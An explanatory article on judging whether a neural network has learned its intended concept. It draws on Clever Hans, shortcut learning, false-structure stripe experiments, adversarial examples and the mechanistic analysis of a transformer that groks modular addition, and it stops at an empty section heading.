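# Evidence that a neural network has learned the intended concept

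## What it means to say that a network has learned a concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. Researchers often describe what a network has learned in terms of concepts, saying that one network "recognises pneumonia" or that another "knows the rules of Othello". The *intended concept* is the rule or category that the people training a network want it to apply. It is hard to establish that a network does apply it, because the evidence usually begins as a list of correct answers, and a different rule could have produced the same list. Psychologists faced this problem long before computers existed, when they tested whether a horse could do arithmetic.

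Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped a hoof to answer questions that involved adding, reading words and working out dates. He could also answer when von Osten was away, and in September 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf correctly concluded that there was no trickery. This ruled out fraud, which was one alternative to the claim that Hans could calculate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that most experts then accepted that animals could think much as people do.

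Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst kept the questions the same and varied whether the questioner knew the answer. His book *Clever Hans* (1907) reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the total. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head as the count reached the number they expected.

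The blinders showed that Hans needed to see somebody but not what he was looking for, so Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14; twenty-six such tests came out the same way. The horse's ordinary mistakes fitted too, since a head jerk that came a moment early or late produced an answer one too low or one too high. In an earlier round of tests, von Osten had supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans was right in 72% of those 39. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that he needed no visual cue, as some newspapers reported.

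### Training, and what the examples leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image, and outputs a label or a probability for each possible label. It computes this output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear step, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) writes the function as f_θ, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network processes labelled examples, and an algorithm measures how far its outputs are from the labels and repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples kept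 out of training. Both steps compare the network's outputs with the labels, not with the concept itself.

Suppose the training examples are ten numbers. The numbers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are labelled "yes", and 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 are labelled "no". The intended concept is "prime number", but the rule "odd number" gives the same ten answers. The two rules disagree on 9, which is odd but not prime. Until somebody asks about 9 (or 15, or 2), the answers fit both rules equally well. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, which means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. "Odd number" is a *proxy* here, a rule that gives the same answers as the intended concept on the data seen so far but different answers elsewhere. Many other rules also fit the data. If the task covers the twenty whole numbers from 3 to 22, ten of them have no label yet and each could be "yes"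 or "no", so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules fit the training examples perfectly.

A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training examples can reveal that a network has merely memorised those examples. It can't reveal that the network has learned "odd number" instead of "prime" if the source supplies only odd primes and even numbers above 2, because the two rules agree on every such item (17, 22, 19, 38 and so on). Let ε be the probability that the proxy and the concept disagree on an item from the source. A network that follows the proxy will score 1 − ε on average, and a test of n items will contain no disagreements with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the prime example ε is zero, so this probability is 1 however large the test. If ε is one in a thousand, a thousand-item test contains no disagreements about 37% of the time, and otherwise it usually contains one or two, which look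 like noise.

Real networks do learn proxies in this way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to chance accuracy when the stars and moons swapped positions, because it had learned location. Two other rules would also have fit the training data: shape, which people use, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used location. The rule a network learns therefore depends on both the data and the network's *inductive bias*, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules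 over others that fit the data equally well.

One can always invent another rival rule. "Prime, except that 1,009 counts as composite" will survive any finite set of tests that omits 1,009. If that were a good reason to withhold belief, we could not accept any empirical generalisation, about networks or anything else. The rivals worth testing are the ones a network could plausibly have learned, such as "odd number". People are unlikely to think of all of them, though. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews evidence that networks learn features that predict the label reliably but that no human uses.

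### Three different claims

People who say that a network has learned a concept may mean that it answers correctly on a test set, and testing is enough to support that claim. If the network makes no mistakes on n items drawn at random from a source, its error rate on that source is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 correct answers out of 300 put the rate under 1%. The calculation doesn't apply to items from other sources, and it assumes that the test items did not leak into the training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe such leaks as increasingly hard to prevent when models train on text from across the web.

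They may mean, more ambitiously, that the network computes the same function as the intended concept over a stated range of inputs, so that it gives the right answer for every input in the range. Establishing this outright requires a written definition of the right answer, and then either a check of every input or a proof. For primes between 3 and 22, twenty checks are enough. Nobody has such a definition for "this image shows a fire truck", so testers rely on samples, spread as widely over the range as they can manage. Even perfect accuracy within the range is no reason to trust the network outside it. Between 3 and 8, "odd" and "prime" are the same function, so a network that follows "odd" classifies every number there correctly, but it would also classify 9 as prime.

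Saying that a network has learned a concept can also mean that it reaches its answers by a procedure, or through an internal representation, that corresponds to the concept. A list of twenty stored answers can correctly classify the numbers from 3 to 22 as prime or not prime without testing whether any of them is divisible by another number. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) explains the distinction in the vision scientist David Marr's terms. Two systems that solve the same task match at the "computational" level, even if they use different algorithms.

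Networks can compute the same function by different procedures. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two small networks, one with feedback between its units and one in which signals pass one way along a chain, that have identical output probabilities for every input at a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 as to which network it is after about 17 trials. The researchers also trained 30 networks to track whether a string of binary digits had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where each network kept the running answer, they replaced the activity of chosen units with those units' activity on a different string and checked whether the output switched to that string's answer. Making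 it switch more than 90% of the time took two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfect accuracy therefore did not settle how the networks were built inside. The difference in the number of units does not show that any of the networks followed a proxy, since two units or three may hold the same odd-or-even tally.

Behaviour is still useful evidence about procedure if the candidate procedures produce different outputs for some inputs. Hans's off-by-one errors, for example, were evidence that he was responding to the head jerk. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that behavioural data help researchers work out which mechanisms to look for.

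The right procedure does not guarantee the right function either. A child who knows how to add will sometimes make mistakes and, in Freiesleben's example, may add positive numbers well but fail with negative ones. Learning a concept is therefore a matter of degree. Whether function or procedure matters more depends on how the network will be used. A machine that sorts the same parts under the same lighting for years needs little besides accuracy. A network used in untested conditions must compute the right function there too, and knowing its procedure is often the best reason to expect that it will.

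### The kinds of test

A *specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do, such as "for n above 1, answer yes exactly when no whole number other than 1 and n divides n." *Formal verification* proves that a network's output meets a specification for every input in a stated set. If the specification captures the whole concept, such a proof rules out every proxy that would give a wrong answer within the set, including those nobody thought of. Most concepts like "fire truck" have no specification that could be used to verify a network.

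Without one, testers vary the inputs. *Out-of-distribution evaluation* tests a model on data that differ systematically from its training data. For example, a model trained only on odd primes and even numbers could be tested on 9, 15 and 21. Pfungst's use of questioners who did not know the answers was a test of this kind. A *perturbation suite* is a set of controlled changes to test inputs, chosen so that the right answer stays the same or changes in a known way. A star moved to another corner, for instance, is still a star. Each change tests for particular wrong rules. Randomising the size of the stars and moons makes a rule that counts white pixels fail, but does not affect a rule based on location.

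Pfungst could not observe what happened in the horse's brain, but researchers can record a network's *activations*, the numbers that its units pass from layer to layer. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some quantity from those activations. In *ablation*, researchers remove or neutralise part of the network and measure how much performance is lost. In an *intervention*, as the term is used here, they change the activations to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Swapping in the activity from another string was an example.

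These methods have underdetermination problems of their own. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Barez and colleagues count a probe as causal evidence only once researchers intervene on what it has found. A probe may also find the wrong concept. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the examples used to fit a probe, a supposed detector of basketballs may be a detector of orange. He therefore says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions. Even the results of removing part of a network can be hard to interpret. In one study he discusses, removing units that responded to particular concepts reduced performance on the matching class of image by about 8% on average. The units may have done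 little, or other units may have carried the same information.

Sampling error also affects claims about a network's internal components. He and colleagues used 100 prompts to estimate whether a small group of components in a language model was enough to carry an answer. Claims that fell short of the threshold by half a percentage point still passed 38% of the time.

The name of a method therefore tells us little about whether a network has learned a concept. For toy classifiers and current language models alike, the evidence depends on which rival explanations the test excluded and which it did not. Psychologists have a similar concern with *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. Mitchell gives an example of how long this can take to establish. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push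 it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. The experimenters had controlled for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the infants chose the two puppets about equally often. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

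## Stripe images: why the claim was called a postulate

Image classifiers that label new photographs correctly will often change their answer when somebody makes an *adversarial example* by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) proposed that both the accuracy and the fragility arise because networks learn proxies that correlate with the intended concept in the data but are much easier to disturb. They formally defined such proxies and trained small networks on toy problems to demonstrate them. They also argued that nobody could ever prove the general claim, so they wanted it treated as a *postulate*, which people adopt without proof, support with theory and experiment, and leave open to refutation.

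### A fire truck with a blue line

In their thought experiment, a woman in a foreign country is learning the local word for "fire truck" from pictures. She hears the word whenever a picture contains a fire truck. All of those pictures, and none of the others, also happen to contain a small horizontal blue line. She may conclude that the word means "fire truck", but "horizontal blue line", "blue line" and "line" fit her lessons just as well. More pictures of the same sort will not help her tell which meaning is right.

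Altered pictures can reveal what a learner thinks the word means. Tilting the line stops a learner who thinks it means "horizontal blue line" from using the word, but not one who thinks it means "blue line". Turning the line green exposes the "blue line" mistake too, and erasing the line exposes all three mistakes. A learner who means "fire truck" keeps using the word after each of these changes.

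Thesing and colleagues turn the example into a definition. Let M be the set of all inputs, and let f be the function that labels each input correctly. They call f, together with the statements that define the labels ("shows a fire truck", "does not show a fire truck"), the *original structure*. Let the training set T be a proper subset of M. A *false structure* relative to T is another function g, with its own defining statements, such that g(x) = f(x) for every x in T and g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x elsewhere in M. All of its defining statements must differ from the original ones. If at least two differ but not all, g is a *partial* false structure. The definition does not depend on how often f and g disagree, but Thesing and colleagues suggest measuring this by the probability that f and g differ on a randomly drawn input, which is the ε of the previous section.

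The definition compares functions, so a network that reached all the right answers by a strange internal procedure would not count as having learned a false structure. The definition is also very easy to satisfy. With two labels, even the rule "prime, except that 1,009 counts as composite" is a false structure if 1,009 is not in the training set. By this standard, a network that is right on all its training images and wrong on one other image has learned a false structure, and so has almost every real classifier.

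The conjecture makes a stronger claim, that current training methods force a classifier to learn a false structure instead of the original one. The false structure correlates well with the original, which explains the classifier's success, but it is unstable, so tiny changes to the input flip the answer. It is also simpler than the original, so a network needs fewer examples to learn it and the training algorithm finds it more easily.

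### Sixty striped images

To show this happening, Thesing and colleagues used grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a light stripe three pixels wide on a dark background. The intended concept was the direction of the stripe, horizontal or vertical. The stripe fits in 30 positions in each direction, and the network trained on all 60 resulting images.

The images also differed in shade. Black pixels normally have the value 0 and white pixels the value 1, but the researchers added a = 0.01 to every pixel in the training images with a vertical stripe and subtracted 0.01 from every pixel in those with a horizontal stripe. People cannot normally see the difference, but it adds up over an image's 1,024 pixels. Without the shading, the pixel values sum to 3 × 32 = 96, all from the stripe. With it, they sum to 96 + 1024a = 106.24 for vertical stripes and 96 − 1024a = 85.76 for horizontal ones.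 In the training images, therefore, the pixels sum to more than 96 exactly when the stripe is vertical.

The network had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones. It processed all 60 images as a single batch ten times, so its weights were adjusted only ten times. The researchers then tested it on two sets of 1,000 images, with the size of the shift drawn at random between 0.009 and 0.010. In one set the shading matched the training images, and the network scored 100%. In the other the shading was reversed, with vertical stripes slightly darker and horizontal ones slightly lighter. The two sets look the same to a person, but the network scored 0% on the reversed one. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the network must have been responding to the shading to get every image wrong.

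That makes "pixel sum above 96" the obvious candidate for the rule it had learned. Thesing and colleagues tested this by making the shifts smaller:

| Size of the shift | Accuracy, shading as in training | Accuracy, shading reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.010 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.008 to 0.009 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 98.5% | 0.6% |

If the network had followed the pixel-sum rule, every row would show 100% and 0%, since even a shift of 0.006 gives totals of 102.1 and 89.9, far from the cutoff of 96. A different cutoff can't explain the figures either. To misjudge any image with a shift between 0.007 and 0.008, the cutoff would have to be above 103.2 or below 88.8. The network would then misjudge every vertical image, or every horizontal one, at the smaller shifts in the last row, and its accuracy there would be about 50% rather than the observed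 98.5%. So no rule with a single cutoff on the pixel sum fits, and something else about the images, perhaps the position of the stripe, must also have affected the answers. Thesing and colleagues conclude that the learned rule is probably close to the pixel-sum rule, but they do not determine its exact form.

Some drift was unavoidable. As the shift shrinks to zero, the two test sets become the same 60 pictures, so the two scores have to meet. A network's output varies continuously with its input, so it could follow the pixel-sum rule at every shift, however small, only if all 60 unshaded images lay exactly on the border between its two labels.

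In the appendix, the researchers explain that they ran the training code a few times to get a score of exactly 0% on the reversed images, because it sometimes produced a network with a slightly different false structure that did not score exactly 0%. The experiment shows that a network can learn shade instead of direction while getting every familiar image right, but the researchers did not study how often, or under what conditions, training leads to a false structure.

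### A cue of one ten-thousandth

Their other experiment has a cleaner design because it can also detect a network that has learned the intended rule. Each input is a pair of numbers. The correct label depends only on the first number, which lies between about 0.74 and 1. The label is determined by whether 20 divided by this number, rounded up, is odd or even. This splits the range into seven intervals with alternating labels. In some training sets, the second number also reveals the label, because it is 0.0001 for one label and 0 for the other. In the rest, it is always 0.

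Two test sets cover the whole range of the first number. One keeps the giveaway and the other sets the second number to 0 throughout. A network that relies on the giveaway will be right on the first test set and will give the same label to everything in the second. A network that ignores it will answer identically on both, and if it has learned the intended rule, it will be right on both. Thesing and colleagues trained four networks:

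| Training examples | Second number in training | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | gives the label away | the giveaway |
| 5,000 | always 0 | neither rule |
| 5,000 | gives the label away | the giveaway |
| 10,000 | always 0 | the intended rule |

Thesing and colleagues describe the last network's training data inconsistently. When they set up the experiment, they say the second number is 0 in that data, but in their conclusion they label it as the set with the giveaway. The first description must be the right one, because they also say in the conclusion that the intended rule is impossible to learn when the giveaway is present.

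The experiment supports the claim about simplicity, since seven examples were enough to learn the giveaway but 5,000 were too few to learn the intended rule. It also clearly shows the instability, because changing the second number by 0.0001 flips the answer. The failure was not caused by a shortage of units. The researchers proved that 28 hidden units, four for each interval, can represent the intended rule everywhere except close to the boundaries, and the trained networks had 104. (The rule had been substantially harder to learn with narrower networks.) However, the word "impossible" is too strong, because it rests on two networks, neither of which had 10,000 examples with the giveaway.

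### Is it like the speed of light?

Thesing and colleagues say their conjecture can never be a theorem because computers round numbers and training stops at settings that approximately minimise the error, rarely if ever at the true minimum. A theorem about exact minimisers would therefore not describe the networks people actually have. They compare the conjecture to the statement that the speed of light is constant, which physicists can support with theory and experiment but cannot prove mathematically. To support the conjecture, they cite other researchers' earlier findings that networks confidently gave everyday labels to images people cannot recognise, that changing one pixel could change a label, and that a single nearly invisible pattern, added to many images, could change more than 90% of their labels.

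They propose as a postulate the negative claim that networks do not learn the concepts people intend. A developer who says that a network recognises fire trucks is making the positive claim, usually about one network. Asking what would refute each claim helps show whether the two have the same status. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the philosopher Karl Popper's observation that no number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, but one white raven can disprove it.

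The claim "This network labels every picture in M correctly" has the same form as the statement about ravens. One wrong label refutes it, but correct labels prove it only if they cover all of M. A single striped image with reversed shading is enough to prove the negative claim that the stripe network does not compute the intended function. For an individual network, then, the positive claim resembles a postulate, rather than the negative one.

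The general conjecture is harder to test than either. It is that every network trained by current methods has some input on which the learned rule and the intended rule give different answers. Refuting it would require a network with no such input, and ordinary testing cannot show that a network has none. The analogy with physics fails here, because a reproducible measurement of light travelling at a different speed would count directly against the postulate about light. The conjecture is testable where people can examine every possible input, as in the toy problem with seven intervals. In that problem, the network trained on 10,000 examples learned the intended rule, so the paper itself contains a counterexample to the conjecture, read literally.

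A more charitable reading comes from elsewhere in the paper, where Thesing and colleagues write that the original structure is very unlikely to be learned when the training set contains a false one. Since false structures always exist under their definition, they presumably mean a simple cue, such as the shading, that predicts the label perfectly. Other people can test this version by adding cues of different strengths, training many networks and counting how many learn the original structure.

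Because the conjecture refers to "current" methods, a defender can also dismiss any stable network by replying that the method used to train it was not a current one. Buchholz and Raidl describe how Imre Lakatos, who revised Popper's account, judged such defences. He allowed scientists to protect a theory with extra assumptions if these led to new content, but not if they merely reinterpreted the theory to escape a contradiction. He also distinguished rejecting a theory from disproving it, and held that scientists do not reject a theory until they have a better one.

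Buchholz and Raidl mainly argue that training itself resembles falsification. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, which the algorithm rejects in favour of one with a lower average error on the training examples. Because the error is an average, the algorithm is unlikely to reject a good hypothesis over one faulty example. The network's architecture stays fixed throughout, like the background knowledge that scientists leave unquestioned during an experiment. Training also tends to end with small weights, which Buchholz and Raidl treat as a preference for simple hypotheses. An important difference, they note, is that scientists look for new observations that might overturn a hypothesis, while the algorithm repeatedly uses the same data.

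This difference explains the stripe result well. All 60 training images fit both direction and shade, so training could not have ruled out shade. Researchers needed a second set of images to do so. Popper favoured simple hypotheses partly because they are easier to refute, but that is an advantage only if somebody tests them.

### Proofs about a finished network

It is possible to prove things about a network even if its training was inexact. Once training stops, the network is a fixed list of numbers that defines a fixed function, and a proof about that function does not depend on how the numbers arose. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with physics, where the mathematical model and the material object are separate things. A neural network is itself specified by mathematics and code, so Nguyen is much less concerned that theory might fail to match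 reality than that networks are complicated and hard to understand.

*Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes one way to guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the label a network gives it. The image's *margin* is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest label scores. If changing the input by some distance can never move a score by more than L times that distance, the margin shrinks by at most 2L times the distance, so no change smaller than the margin divided by 2L can alter the label. For example, if the margin is 1 and L is 10, every input within a distance of 0.05 gets the same label. This rules out adversarial examples within that distance of the image, but it does not show that the label was correct.

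It should be possible to describe in full the rule the network learned for the stripe images. Each of the 60 stripes varies only in its shift, which ranges from −0.01 to 0.01. As the shift changes, the output of a network built from weighted sums, maxima and steps that turn negative numbers into zero follows a series of straight lines. A computer could therefore find every shift at which the answer flips, allowing for rounding when the network runs. Nobody can do the same for fire trucks, because nobody can write down f. Nguyen likewise notes that formal verification remains hard to scale, or else works mainly where people can state precisely what counts as correct. The lack of a specification is a much more serious obstacle to proving the positive claim than rounding errors in training.

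### What mathematicians have proved since

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021), published two years after the stripe paper, proves a theorem about instability. An earlier version of this theorem had been the starting point for the conjecture. The theorem covers an infinite family of classification problems and any network size chosen in advance. Given enough randomly drawn data, three things are true with probability as close to 1 as one likes. First, some network of the chosen size labels all the training and validation points correctly. Second, every network of that size mislabels some of those points after an arbitrarily small change to at most two of the input's coordinates. Third, there is a network of a different size that is correct on all the points and in a small region around each.

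The proof uses a construction much like the toy problem with seven intervals. The correct label alternates as the first coordinate changes, and a tiny second coordinate also reveals the label. A network of fixed size can switch between answers only a limited number of times along a line. If the label alternates more often than that, the network can be accurate only by using the second coordinate, and an equally tiny change to the input removes that information. If the hidden layers have N₁, N₂ and so on units, and q is the number of points on which the network should fail, the number of training and validation points must be at least a constant times [q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2). The desired probability sets a further minimum.

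Bastounis and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning, which fixes the architecture before training, cannot remedy the instability, and that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) can only improve stability by reducing accuracy. This follows for the problems in their family, but it is unknown whether recognising fire trucks is one of them. The theorem also applies to every network of the given size, however it was obtained, so it describes a limit on what such networks can represent. The 2019 conjecture is about which networks training tends to produce. In the seven-interval experiment, a good network of the same size existed but training did not find it, so the failure did not come from a limit on what the network could represent.

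In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues prove a second theorem, about algorithms that can read the training points to any accuracy they request but never exactly. For some training sets, an error-minimising network exists, but no such algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute the network's outputs on the training points with a better than even chance of success. Inexact computation can therefore be the subject of a theorem. The result limits what people can find by training, but not their analysis of a network they already have.

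*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) comes closer to the conjecture because it is about which networks training tends to produce. It studies two-layer networks under an idealised form of training that takes infinitely small steps. Under certain conditions on the data, whenever this training drives the error to zero, it leads to a network that small changes to the input can fool. Yet other networks classify the same data correctly and withstand changes of size √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. The same small change fools every two-layer network that the training might reach. The paper therefore proves the instability part of the conjecture for a restricted class of networks and data, but it does not identify the concept that the network has learned.

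*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) shows that, for large families of data distributions, a network can make no training or validation errors and still be unstable under almost any small change on nearly half of the data. Other networks with the same architecture are equally accurate and stable. There are infinitely many pairs of networks, one stable and one not, whose weights are arbitrarily close and which cannot be distinguished by a perfect validation score. For these problems, at least, a fixed architecture does not rule out stability.

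### Fragile patterns that really predict

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) appeared a month before the stripe paper and explained the same fragility differently. It defines a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. With the two labels written as +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of label × f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input. Features that are useful but not robust can predict labels very well and still be easy to flip. The shade of the striped images is one such feature, since changing every pixel by 0.02 moves the total across 96, from 106.24 to 85.76.

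Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether photographs contain such features naturally. They took the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a new class at random for each one. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the result might be a picture of a dog wrongly labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered test photographs with their proper labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the features a person would recognise were evidence for the wrong class. The new network still scored 43.7%.

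The patterns the network learned from the invisible alterations must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and help predict what they show. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published commentaries, and even those who initially doubted the results ended up replicating and extending them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that traces of robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version, and that another researcher had built adversarial examples that do not exploit predictive features at all.

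Both 2019 papers hold that networks use patterns people do not notice, but they disagree about whether to call those patterns "false". For Ilyas and colleagues, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and a pattern is fragile only relative to a human idea of which images are similar. Thesing and colleagues partly concede this when they list the possibility that false structures carry information people miss as a positive consequence of their conjecture. Whether the word fits depends on what the developers intended. A fragile pattern that predicts the correct labels is sufficient if they want only those labels for photographs from the same source, but it is a proxy, however well it predicts, if they want the network to respond to what a person would call a fire truck.

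Ilyas and colleagues also weakened the claim that current training *forces* networks into unstable rules. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the new images then produced a network that was considerably harder to fool, even on the original photographs, although only the data had changed.

A more recent proposal gives a reason to doubt that fragility shows a network has learned the wrong concept. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, which is known as *superposition*. An attacker can then shift one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap it. If 80 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1,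 the target appears to rise by 0.8. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that were trained to resist attack showed indirect signs of less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the fragility there.

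If they are right, a network could represent whiskers and paws and still be easy to attack. Its wrong answers under attack would meet the permissive definition of a false structure, but they would not show that it had learned a simpler rule instead of "cat". The one-pixel changes and invisible patterns would then give Thesing and colleagues much less support, because these attacks show that networks are unstable but not why.

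Nobody has established the universal conjecture, and the instability it was meant to explain persists. Gorton and Lewis write that adversarial examples still have no widely accepted explanation, and Nguyen writes that they remain easy to construct and hard to characterise or prevent. Narrower results, each tied to particular data, architectures or training methods, have replaced the universal explanation, and the stripe network is best understood as one of these.

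## Modular addition: a concept that can be written down in full

Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and the clock starts again after 12. Addition modulo p uses a clock with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. You add the two numbers and subtract p if the total is p or more, so modulo 113, 100 + 50 = 37. The whole concept fits into a table with p rows and p columns, whereas nobody can write down the correct label for every possible picture of a fire truck. This makes modular addition about the best case there is for proving that a network has learned what its trainers intended.

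### Checking every answer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on part of this table for p = 113. Transformers contain ordinary layers of units and *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the input to another. This one had four attention heads and 512 units. It took two numbers and an equals sign as input and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

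The training set contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, leaving about 8,940 unseen. The network soon answered every training pair correctly while doing badly on the rest, so at that stage it had learned a proxy. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

The examples had not changed, so something else must have favoured the intended rule. Training included *weight decay*, which repeatedly shrinks the weights towards zero and so favours solutions with small weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

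There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can check every answer. An accuracy of "nearly 100%" leaves room for a few mistakes, but the reported loss rules them out. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If the network picks a wrong answer, q is at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A single mistake among the 8,940 unseen pairs would therefore raise their average loss to at least 0.00008. Nanda and colleagues report 0.00000024, so the network gets every pair right. Because the check covers every input, it needs no confidence interval and no assumption about where the test items came from. Rounding errors don't undermine it either, because they are already present when the network is run for the check.

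That settles which function the network computes, but not the procedure it uses.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and concluded that it adds numbers by turning them into angles. The procedure is easiest to follow with an example such as 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°.

First, the network represents each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 sits at 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, which gives (0, 1). Next, it combines the two points using the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

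cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The result, (0.87, 0.5), is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its position on the clock and this point, and picks the answer with the highest score. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

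On a clock with 113 hours, the correct answer's neighbours are so close to it that they score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network distinguishes them better by using several circles at once. On circle k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its *key frequencies*. On circle 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 also scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is just short of the 113 needed for a full turn. It scores much lower on some of the other circles, so if all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

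Cosines and sines at the five frequencies appeared in the trained weights, though nobody had programmed them in. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 units, 433 each closely followed a simple formula involving one frequency.

A good fit could still be a coincidence, or a by-product of some other procedure, so the researchers turned to ablation. Ten patterns of activity across the 512 units carry the cosine and sine for the five frequencies. The researchers removed these patterns, or removed everything else, and measured the loss:

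| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the units' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without the ten patterns. With only the key frequencies, it did slightly better than the full network, so the rest of its computation was only adding noise. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores also increased the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

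The same ablations show that the rotation mechanism was forming before the jump in accuracy. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, but the loss with only the key frequencies kept began to fall, and removing those frequencies increasingly harmed the network's answers on the training pairs. Memorised answers still masked the mechanism during this period, and the test score jumped once weight decay had removed them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use "principled understanding" for the state a network reaches when a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts.

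### The clock and the pizza

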